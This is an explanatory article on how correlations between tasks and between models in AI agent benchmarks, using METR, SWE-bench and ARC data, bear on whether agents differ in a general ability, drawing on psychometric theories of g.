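# Correlation between tasks in AI agent benchmarks and what it says about general ability

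## What is being correlated: models, tasks and scores

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, open web pages or edit files, read the result, and act again. Companies and independent evaluators compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. Agents that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and different agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Evaluators compute both patterns from the same table of results, correlating benchmarks across agents for the first and agents across tasks for the second. Only the first bears on whether agents differ in a general ability, although both can look like signs that agents differ mainly in a single one. Many psychologists have argued, and others have denied, that people differ in this way.

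### How a benchmark fills a table

In an agent benchmark, the model calls tools, explores an environment and eventually submits a solution, whereas a question-and-answer test needs only one reply per question. Unit tests or a check of the environment's final state determine whether the solution counts (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Psychometrics*). In SWE-bench Verified, one of the four coding benchmarks the paper studies, each task is a real issue from a public Python repository. In GSO, the agent has to make a program run faster, and it succeeds only if the program reaches at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version and still passes correctness tests.

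A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the instructions and the loop of actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the scaffold and model together. A row of scores labelled only with the model's name therefore leaves out much of what was measured. The scaffold can make a very large difference, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows for a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a minimal scaffold that lets a model carry forward its own notes, and 98.6% in one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

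Evaluators also have to choose which number to put in each cell. Agents vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat a task and record a success rate. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three. By the same arithmetic, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Any of these rates could go into the table, but each reflects only what the grader (the scoring logic) accepts. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

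Evaluation results form a score matrix with one row per model (strictly, per combination of model and scaffold), one column per task or benchmark, and a score in each cell. Real matrices are large and have many empty cells. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) assembled results for 497 agents, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. That makes about 2.6 million cells, but their corpus holds only 415,470 outcomes, so more than four in five cells are empty. A correlation between two tasks is therefore based only on the agents that happened to attempt both.

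### Two correlations from one matrix

A correlation coefficient measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together around their own averages. In a table with one row per model and one column per task, correlating two columns gives the between-task correlation, which shows whether the models that score high on one task also score high on the other. The between-model correlation compares two rows instead, and shows whether two models succeed and fail on the same tasks.

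These need not match, and in the invented example below they differ almost as much as they could. Each cell is a success rate over many runs.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Model C | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Model D | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | |

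All four models nearly always succeed on task 1, succeed about half the time on task 2 and nearly always fail on task 3. Every pair of models is therefore highly correlated, with the lowest correlation, about 0.975, between C and D.

Every score is exactly five points above or below its column's average. For models A, B, C and D, the signs of these differences are +, +, −, − on task 1, +, −, +, − on task 2, and +, −, −, + on task 3. Multiplying the differences for any two tasks, model by model, gives two positive and two negative products of equal size. These sum to zero, so every pair of tasks has a correlation of exactly 0. Knowing that a model is above average on task 1 doesn't help predict whether it is above average on task 2.

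Comparing two rows (models) removes each model's overall level and leaves the difficulty of the tasks, which is common to all the models and makes any two rows look alike. Comparing two columns (tasks) removes each task's difficulty and leaves the differences between models, where a general ability would have to show up. A high correlation between rows is therefore no evidence of a general ability, because even models with quite unrelated strengths will produce one if the tasks range from easy to nearly impossible. If instead the tasks were all equally hard and the models ranged from weak to strong, the columns would correlate almost perfectly, while the rows would contain little but noise.

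### The positive manifold

Psychologists have long studied between-task correlations in people. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared tests of discrimination in sound, light and weight with estimates of intelligence. He found that scores on quite different tests correlated positively, and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain this. When every between-task correlation in a set of tests is above zero, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, which is a useful point of comparison for AI systems.

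Researchers apply the term to AI in a strict and a loose sense. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, requires every pair of benchmarks to correlate positively, over at least five models that have scores on both. With only five models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, requires only that the average correlation be positive.

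His own data show a faint positive manifold in the loose sense but none in the strict sense. He took 23 programs from a 2015 video-game competition and treated 245 game levels as tasks. Of the 29,890 pairs of levels, 17,464 (about 58%) correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.106. The average is low partly because of how he prepared the data. On some levels every program had scored zero, so he added tiny random numbers to make a correlation possible, and those levels pull the average towards zero. The programs also predate agents that run on language models, so the figure is no guide to current systems, but it does suggest that a collection of AI systems need not have a positive manifold.

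How strongly tests correlate also depends on who takes them. Hernández-Orallo recounts that Spearman split the people he had tested by ability and found a mean correlation of 0.47 in the group of normal ability and 0.78 in the group of low ability. The reason for the gap is still disputed, and one suspicion is that the abler group varied less. Similarly, the same AI benchmarks can correlate strongly over one set of models and weakly over another, so a correlation means little unless we know which models were included.

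### The general factor and the first component

A general factor is one unobserved variable that statistically accounts for most of the correlation between tests. Researchers look for one using factor analysis, which models each test score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus a remainder specific to that test. It then finds the weights, called loadings, that best reproduce the observed correlations. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.49, a loading of 0.7 on every test reproduces all the correlations, and the factor accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in each test. Ilić and Gignac put the usual share for the human general factor at 40 to 50%, about what correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 would imply.

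Principal component analysis is a close relative that involves no unobserved variable. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance in the score matrix. Because it also takes in some of the remainder peculiar to each test, its share comes out larger than the factor's. For K tests with mean correlation r, the share is approximately

share of first component ≈ (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

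If each test is standardised to have variance 1, the total variance is K. A sum that weights every test equally, scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1, has variance 1 + (K − 1)r. If all pairs of tests have the same non-negative correlation, no other weighting with this scaling gives a higher variance, so the formula is exact for the first component. Otherwise, unequal weights can give a higher variance, and the formula is a lower bound.

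| Mean correlation | 3 tests | 5 tests | 12 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 40% | 31% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 60% | 54% | 50.5% |

The first component's share of the variance therefore depends on the number of tests (K) as well as on their correlation (r). Three tests that correlate at 0.25 give the same share as a very large number of tests that correlate at 0.50. Even in the example with four invented models, where the tasks do not correlate at all, the first component has a third of the variance. A finding that one component "explains 60%" of the results is hard to interpret without the number of benchmarks, and mean correlations are a better way to compare studies that use different numbers of benchmarks.

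Other common measures have the same weakness. Krakauer also reports the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the second largest. An eigenvalue is the variance that one component captures. With every correlation at 0.50, the ratio is 6 for five tests and 13 for twelve. A large first component also does not guarantee a positive manifold. If two tests correlate at −0.9, the first component has 95% of the variance, even though models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

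Krakauer distinguishes two senses of a general factor, or *g*. Psychometric *g* is a regularity in a table of scores, while psychological *g* is a real capacity that causes the regularity. One can accept psychometric *g* and still reject psychological *g*, since shared training data or overlap between the skills that tests draw on could also produce positive correlations.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

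Principal components usually take whole benchmarks as columns. For single tasks, which an agent passes or fails, researchers more often use item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. The simplest of them, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An agent's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower.

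*CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, applies the formula to 250 tasks that every agent attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success is 77%, 61% and 42% for the three tiers of agent, which puts their abilities at about 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 relative to that task. Sixty-six tasks (48 to 78 with statistical uncertainty) have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so its fitted chance of success on each is below 50%. The formula ranks the agents in the same order as their plain success rates, but it also puts agents and tasks on a common scale. When many scores are missing, it can also adjust for some agents having faced harder tasks than others.

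Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of one part for the model and one for the scaffold. The same agent rarely appears on more than one leaderboard, but the same model or scaffold often does, so this split lets them combine results across leaderboards.

Krsteski and Meyer warn that a task's estimated difficulty may be inflated because the grader is too strict or because nobody could complete the task, and that an agent's estimated ability may partly reflect the quality of its scaffold. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) names two assumptions behind the formula. The first is that one underlying variable mainly drives an agent's results, and the second is that results on separate tasks are independent once ability and difficulty are known. The paper adds that this independence can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. Correlation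 that remains between tasks after accounting for ability is called local dependence.

A good fit does not show that the single ability exists either. If all four invented models have the same ability, 0, and the three tasks have difficulties of −2.2, 0 and 2.2, the formula yields 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 for every model and misses each cell by just five points. This fit comes entirely from the differences in task difficulty, which also explain much of the fit in real data. In Krsteski and Meyer's matrix, the fitted abilities and difficulties together rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93.7% of the time. With every task set to the same difficulty, the figure falls to 71.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

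### Three meanings of "general"

Even if correlations between tasks are high, whether agents have a "general ability" depends on what the phrase means, and writers on AI use it in at least three ways.

Ilić and Gignac treat artificial general intelligence as a property of a population. Following an earlier proposal by Gignac and Szodorai, they identify it with the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between scores on different tasks, rather than with a level of performance. On this view, weak systems can show it as well as strong ones, and so can animals. Researchers have reported general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A strong general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, so a single system does not have one.

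Breadth, by contrast, is a property of one system, namely how evenly it performs across kinds of task. Models can all be uneven even when their scores on different tasks are perfectly correlated. If every model were twenty points better at coding than at web browsing, the between-task correlation could still be 1. Breadth is also hard to measure. Hernández-Orallo calls an agent general if it has similar success over a wide range of tasks, and he accepts the odd consequence that an agent that fails at everything counts as general. The obvious statistic, the variance of an agent's scores, depends on their size. In his example, one agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. Their profiles have the same shape, but the second agent's scores have four times the variance. With pass-or-fail results, the variance depends only on the success rate, so it cannot separate breadth from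 ability.

Transfer is an improvement on tasks that a training change did not target. This is closest to what worries François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC benchmarks. He argues, in Krakauer's summary, that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can increase skill with enough training data without any gain in general reasoning. Consider a developer that trains each new model separately on coding, browsing and mathematics. Its later models would beat its earlier ones at all three, so the between-task correlations would be high, and the latest model might be broad as well. Yet more training on coding might do nothing for browsing. Scores from finished models do not show whether transfer occurred, so researchers have to change the training for one kind of task and measure performance on the others.

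## Why tasks can correlate without one underlying ability

Whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, factor analysis finds a general factor. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, stress that this is a mathematical necessity, so the factor provides no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. These positive correlations, known as the positive manifold, still need an explanation. Spearman attributed them to a single ability, but psychologists have since described at least three mechanisms that produce the same correlations without one. Correlations in tables of AI scores have further possible causes, and the most important is that the tables usually pool models from several years.

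### One cause behind every test

Spearman thought of *g*, the one variable behind all the tests in his model, as a kind of mental energy. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare such a cause to temperature. Readings from several mediocre thermometers correlate across places because the thermometers in each place all respond to the same temperature. An economic index, by contrast, summarises the state of an economy but does not cause it. Psychologists call a variable like temperature reflective and one like the index formative, and much of the dispute over *g* is about which kind it is.

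In people, some tests still correlate after researchers control for *g*. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation, so later theorists added narrower abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between *g* and the tests.

Differences between people also reveal little about what happens inside one person. Someone who beats most people at vocabulary will probably beat most people at mental rotation too, but Kovacs and Conway point out that he need not use the same ability for both. Brain damage can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse, which is hard to explain if both depend on one ability. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, agreed that it is not a mental process and suggested that it reflects some property that affects every process, such as the speed of mental operations. Candidates for that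 property have explained little so far. Kovacs and Conway consider the integrity of the brain's white matter promising, yet it accounts for only about 10% of the variance in *g*.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) discusses the same claim in AI research. It uses the term realism for the view that a system does well on many tasks because its result on each one derives from the same latent property. It contrasts this with generality, which it defines as average performance across tasks. A system can have generality without any such property.

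### Many small skills, sampled by each test

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many independent elements, or bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Tests then correlate because their samples overlap. An invented example with six skills and four agent tasks shows how.

| Skill | Fix a bug | Analyse data | Book a trip | Research a question |
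|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | yes | yes | | |
| Following rules | yes | | yes | |
| Reading long documents | yes | | | yes |
| Arithmetic | | yes | yes | |
| Weighing evidence | | yes | | yes |
| Navigating websites | | | yes | yes |

Suppose that the skills vary independently from model to model, each with variance 1, and that a model's score on a task is the sum of the three skills the task needs. Every score then has variance 3. Any two tasks share exactly one skill, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/3. A single factor with a loading of 0.58 on every task reproduces these correlations perfectly, and the first principal component accounts for half the variance, even though no skill is needed for more than two of the four tasks.

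The result holds for large random samples too. If one test draws on a random fraction p₁ of a large pool of N skills and another on a fraction p₂, they share about p₁p₂N skills, and

correlation ≈ p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

The correlation between two tests is then a product of two loadings, the same pattern that a single common cause produces. Tests that each draw on half the pool would correlate at about 0.5, close to the human average. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) therefore call the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

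Evidence from outside the correlation table has counted against Thomson's theory. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections by Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. First, the formula implies that a test's loading depends on how many bonds it samples, but some very narrow tests have high loadings. Second, visual and memory scanning seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related but correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, whereas under random sampling one would expect a general one. By 2017, van der Maas and colleagues were less sure that these findings were robust.

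A more basic weakness is that Thomson never said what the bonds were. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) argues that a sampling model has limited value until someone ties the bonds to a psychological account of how people do the tests. The same applies to agents, because anyone can explain a correlation after the fact by naming a skill that two tasks might share. Researchers therefore need to list the skills before they look at the scores.

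### Skills that help one another grow

In Thomson's model the overlap lies in the tests. The 2006 paper by van der Maas and colleagues puts the cause earlier, in development. Its authors ask the reader to imagine a survey of small lakes in which water quality, plant life and animal life all correlate. A biologist need not conclude that lakes have a *g*, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another, and a lake that does well in one respect comes to do well in others. The authors propose that mental skills do the same. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, and model it with an equation from population biology:

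dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of skill i, aᵢ its speed of growth, Kᵢ the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ the help it gets from each other skill j. Growth stops when each skill equals its own limit plus the help from the others:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Skills that help each other become correlated even if their limits are uncorrelated across people. If two skills help each other by an amount c and their limits have equal variance, the correlation is 2c/(1 + c²), or 0.47 for c = 0.25. Weaker links are enough when there are more skills. If ten skills all help one another equally, c = 0.075 produces a correlation of 0.50.

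Van der Maas and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that a mutualism model with equal links and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances. A single round of testing therefore can't distinguish them, but repeated testing can, because only mutualism implies that a person's present level in one skill affects later growth in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a *g* model did, and better than a model in which reasoning helps knowledge grow but not the reverse. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning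 in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. A simulation in that study indicated that, if a rival model had been true, it would almost certainly have fitted a dataset of this size better.

This is good evidence that two skills help each other, but it is far from showing that such help produces the whole positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway doubt that help passes so easily between distant skills, and think mutualism better explains why related skills form clusters. Gilles Gignac objects that *g* is stable from the age of three, whereas under mutualism the correlations should build up through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong.

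### Bottlenecks that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory descends from Thomson's. It replaces his unspecified bonds with domain-specific processes, such as verbal or spatial processing, and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Tests of many kinds require the executive processes. In one example, a person must continue the number series 2, 4, 8 by choosing from 9, 12, 14 and 20. The obvious answer, 16, is missing. To reach 14 (the differences are 2, 4 and 6), the person has to drop the obvious rule and look for another, as many puzzles made of shapes also require. According to Conway and colleagues, there is still no general ability, because no single process is used in every item of every test.

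The processes combine differently from Thomson's bonds, which simply add up. Within a domain, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another. Across domains it cannot, because a person must get through every part of an item to solve it:

chance of success = chance of passing the executive part × chance of passing the verbal part × …

If two people have chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of passing the verbal part of an item, and both always pass the executive part, their chances of solving the item are also 0.9 and 0.5. If both pass the executive part only one time in five, their chances of solving the item fall to 0.18 and 0.10, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8. Executive processes thus act as a bottleneck that hides differences in specific skills.

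The theory therefore predicts that tests correlate more strongly in groups where the bottleneck limits performance, which would account for Spearman's finding of higher correlations in his less able group. It also accounts for the digit-repetition results that were a problem for Thomson's model. Repeating digits backwards puts demands on executive processes, while repeating them forwards mainly uses storage, so the two need not correlate strongly. The theory is weakest in its account of executive processes, which Conway and colleagues admit the original version treated as a black box.

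Kovacs and Conway point out that a process contributes to correlations only if the test-takers differ in it, which matters for AI. For example, some puzzles require colour vision, but colour vision explains none of the differences in scores among people who all have it. In a group where many people see colours poorly, it may explain a great deal of them.

### Causes specific to AI models

Krakauer suggests that some of the correlations in models' scores may arise because developers train the models on overlapping collections of internet text. Text that every model has learned equally well makes the models more alike, but it doesn't make tasks correlate, because it gives no model an advantage over another. Shared text affects correlations between tasks only when some models have learned more of it than others. A model trained on more and cleaner text about programming, travel and science would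 have an advantage on tasks in all three, even if what it learned about each didn't help with the others.

Developers can create the same pattern deliberately, by training separately for each skill. A company with a larger budget can do this for more skills, so its models would do better on a wide range of tasks because of the budget. Krakauer notes that developers also know the benchmarks and optimise for them, a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks. The effect of budget might grow over time if sales of a good coding model pay for training in other skills.

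Agent tasks share bottlenecks, because every task requires an agent to issue valid tool calls, recover from errors and keep track of a long history of actions. Suppose an agent's success rate on a task is P × S, where P is its chance of meeting these common demands and S is its chance of doing the specific work. Let P be 0.4 for half the agents and 0.9 for the other half, and let S be 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, independently of P and of S on other tasks. Two tasks then correlate at 0.61, although the specific skills are unrelated. If P rises to 0.95 for half the agents and 1 for the rest, the correlation falls to 0.01. Strong correlations between tasks among early agents could therefore fade as tool use becomes reliable, even if the relationships between specific skills stay the same.

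The scaffold can also make scores correlate across tasks. When the rows of a score matrix use different scaffolds, a good scaffold may raise every score in its row, and the ARC Prize results for GPT-6 Astra show how large that effect can be. Giving every model the same scaffold removes this source of correlation but may introduce another, because some models may work better than others with its tool formats and instructions on every task.

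The choice of benchmarks may also add to the correlations. A benchmark on which stronger models score no better than weaker ones looks broken, and its makers may revise it or never publish it. A developer announcing a new model has reason to show the benchmarks on which it improved. Both practices favour benchmarks that match the existing ranking of models. Psychologists face a partly opposite pressure, because they often try to build tests that each measure a single narrow ability. Kovacs and Conway find it revealing that such tests correlate anyway. Their argument is weaker for AI benchmarks if people selected those benchmarks for agreement.

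### How pooling models of different ages raises correlations

Newer models are generally trained with more compute and better methods, and they beat older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that the range of models compared therefore substantially affects the correlations. Scores on METR's time-horizon tasks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks could rank them differently.

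A short derivation gives the size of this range effect. Let T be a model's position on the trend over time and eᵢ its departure on task i from what is usual for its date, both scaled to variance 1. The standardised score is then

score on task i = √b × T + √(1 − b) × eᵢ

The squared weights add up to 1, so the trend supplies a share b of each task's variance. To get the correlation between two tasks, multiply their scores and take the average over models. The trend terms contribute b. The departures contribute (1 − b)w, where w is the correlation among contemporaries. The cross terms average zero if departures are unrelated to the trend. So

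pooled correlation = b + (1 − b)w

With b = 0.7 and w = 0.1, this gives 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73. Contemporaries that are good at one task would be barely more likely to be good at another, yet the pooled table would show a strong positive manifold. Read in reverse, the formula shows how little a pooled correlation of 0.73 reveals about contemporaries:

| Share of variance from the trend (b) | Correlation among contemporaries (w) |
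|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 |

The derivation assumes that every task has the same share b, that all tasks follow the same trend, and that w is the same in every period. If the shares differ, √(b₁b₂) replaces b in the first term, and √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)) replaces 1 − b in the second. If coding improved early and browsing late, their trends would correlate at less than 1, and the first term would shrink in proportion. The formula is only a rough guide to Epoch's figures because it describes ordinary correlations, while Epoch correlates ranks.

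### Studies that could separate the explanations

Several of these mechanisms can operate together, and a single table of scores often fits more than one of them. But each has a consequence that researchers could look for in other data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Changing the one ability moves every task in proportion to its loading, even tasks with no skills in common | Change one part of the training and measure many unrelated tasks |
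| Sampling | The correlation follows the share of skills two tasks have in common, and vanishes if they have none | List each task's skills in advance, then compare the overlap with the correlations |
| Mutualism | Strength in one skill precedes faster growth in another | Save copies of a model throughout training and test each copy on both skills |
| Process overlap | Correlations weaken once every agent passes the bottleneck | Remove a common demand, for example by repairing invalid tool calls, and recompute |
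| Trend over time | Correlations shrink among models of the same age and compute | Compare models within a narrow window |
| Shared training text | Withholding one kind of text harms the tasks it covers and breaks their link with the rest | Train otherwise identical models on different text |
| Developers' effort | Tasks stop correlating where developers choose different priorities | Compare specialised models with general ones of similar compute |
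| Scaffold | Correlations change when the same models run in other scaffolds | Run every model in every scaffold |
| Choice of benchmarks | Tasks drawn without regard to model rankings correlate less | Sample tasks from a list of real work and keep them all |

Lower correlations among models released within a narrow period would not refute a common cause, because those models would also vary less in any real general ability. Training on one skill can improve another through a general ability, through a skill that both tasks use, or because the two skills reinforce each other, so transfer alone does not distinguish Spearman's explanation from the other two. Transfer would be stronger evidence for his explanation if the gains extended to tasks that share no identifiable skill with the trained one and were proportional to those tasks' loadings on the general factor.

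### The case for a real common cause

General factors from different sets of tests can agree closely without one underlying ability, because the agreement follows from the correlations between tests, whatever causes them. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the average score on twenty tests will correlate at 0.95 with the average on twenty others. This weakens the argument that *g* seems to be a property of the people tested because it barely depends on which tests they take. In support of that argument, defenders of *g* can point to research cited by Krakauer, in which general factors from independently built sets of human tests correlated above 0.95. They can also point out that *g* predicts job performance, education and health.

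Another reply is that the rival theories bring *g* back under a different name. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and adds that Thomson did not claim to describe how the mind physically works. A 2016 commentary on Kovacs and Conway's article makes a similar claim about process overlap in its title, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*. This reply has some merit, because if a few executive processes limit performance on most tests, a person who is strong in all of them will be hard to tell from a person with high general ability. Kovacs and Conway answer that these processes are distinct and can fail separately.

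The reply is stronger for AI because training compute is an obvious candidate for the common cause. A defender can argue that more compute improves one network, which then does every task, so the trend that the range formula sets aside as b is the general ability itself. Task scores would correlate weakly among models released around the same time because those models differ little in general ability, much as height explains little about which professional basketball players are best. Krakauer leaves room for this view by treating correlations that come from a shared mechanism of inference as closer to evidence of a real general capacity than correlations that come from shared text or the passage of time.

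More compute could raise scores on many tasks by improving a single capacity or by allowing more separate training in each skill, and the scores of successive models would look the same in both cases. If extra compute spent on coding alone left browsing scores unchanged, that would count against a single capacity. If browsing improved too, separate training could not fully explain the correlation, though skills common to both tasks still might.

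## Evidence from individual agent tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported an average correlation of about 0.73 "between the tasks that models can complete". The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI agents can do. The paper's appendix shows that this is a correlation between models, although the quoted wording suggests one between tasks, which would be relevant to general ability.

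### METR's 170 tasks

The tasks come from three suites, which differ greatly in how long they take a skilled person.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (software, security, machine learning and reasoning) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a subtle bug in a machine-learning library |
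| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings |

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 models that were at the frontier when released and 4 that were close to it, from GPT-2 (2019) to o3 (2025). They ran each model about eight times on each task, so each cell in their score matrix is a success rate. Most models used the same basic scaffold on the longer tasks, but o1-preview and o1 had trouble using tools, so they were given different scaffolds. GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, so the researchers gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task.

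They then correlated the success rates of each pair of models across the tasks. The average correlation is 0.73 in the main text and 0.71 in the appendix. The figures may differ because the appendix analyses processed the data slightly differently. The wide range of task difficulty raises both figures.

### How easy and hard tasks produce agreement

An invented example with the same number of tasks shows how large this effect can be. Two models both solve 66 tasks and both fail another 52. On each of the remaining 52, a coin toss decides whether the first model solves it, and a separate toss decides for the second. On average:

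- each model solves 66 + 26 = 92 tasks, or 54.1%
- both models solve 66 + 13 = 79 tasks, or 46.5%
- covariance = 0.465 − 0.541² = 0.172
- variance of each model's results = 0.541 × 0.459 = 0.248
- correlation = 0.172 / 0.248 = 0.69

The models correlate at 0.69 even though they agree on the contested tasks only as often as expected by chance. This is a range effect across tasks. If the contested results correlated at w instead of zero, the overall correlation would be 0.69 + 0.31w, which has the same form as the formula for pooling models of different ages. A correlation of 0.12 on the contested tasks would raise the overall correlation to METR's 0.73.

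The choice of tasks also affects the correlation. Removing the 66 easy tasks lowers the correlation in the example from 0.69 to 0.33, and removing the 52 impossible ones as well lowers it to zero, even though the two models stay the same.

METR's real suites are less sharply divided, but the average success rates follow the same pattern.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
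| Claude 3 Opus | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| o4-mini | – | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| o3 | – | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Most models' average scores are near 1 on the shortest tasks and near 0 on RE-Bench, though o3 and o4-mini had begun to solve some RE-Bench tasks. These averages can be used to estimate roughly how much correlation comes from differences between the suites alone. If two models' results were unrelated within each suite, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o would still correlate at 0.51 or more, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.31 or more. Both figures are minimums because they assume that a model always solves or always fails a given task, which makes the variance as large as possible. The rest of the observed correlation must come from within the suites, mainly from HCAST, where the longest task takes a person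 about 1,800 times as long as the shortest.

The same arithmetic may help explain a pattern in METR's matrix that Daniel Filan raised when he interviewed David Rein, one of the paper's authors, for the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models from GPT-4 onwards correlate much more with one another than earlier models do. Filan wondered whether developers had settled on similar training data or had all begun to train for software engineering. Rein did not know, and said the pattern might be an artefact of METR's scaffolds, because the oldest models needed a different set-up.

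A third possibility is that the results of models with very different success rates cannot correlate strongly. By the averages above, GPT-3.5 solves about 37% of the 170 tasks and o1 about 70%. If each task is scored as pass or fail, their correlation could reach only about 0.51, even if o1 solved every task that GPT-3.5 did. Models from GPT-4 onwards have more similar success rates, so their correlations can be higher.

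### Agreement beyond task length

The obvious difference between METR's tasks is how long they take people. When Kwa and colleagues regressed success rates on the logarithm of human time, length accounted for about 80% of the variation. To see whether models agree about anything else, they computed an excess success rate for each model and task:

excess success = (observed success − predicted success) / predicted success

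The prediction is based on the task's length and the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. For example, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so its predicted success rate on a 39-minute task is 50%. If it succeeded in six runs out of eight, its excess would be (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.5. If it succeeded in two, its excess would be −0.5.

These excess rates correlated at 0.38 between models on average, compared with 0.71 for the raw success rates. Task length therefore explains much of the agreement, but some tasks also tend to be easier or harder across models than their length would predict.

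Six tasks drawn from five issues in METR's own code repository show that models can struggle with the same task but can also differ widely. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in less than five minutes, but three models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. Another task also took a maintainer about five minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on it in all five attempts, while GPT-4o never did.

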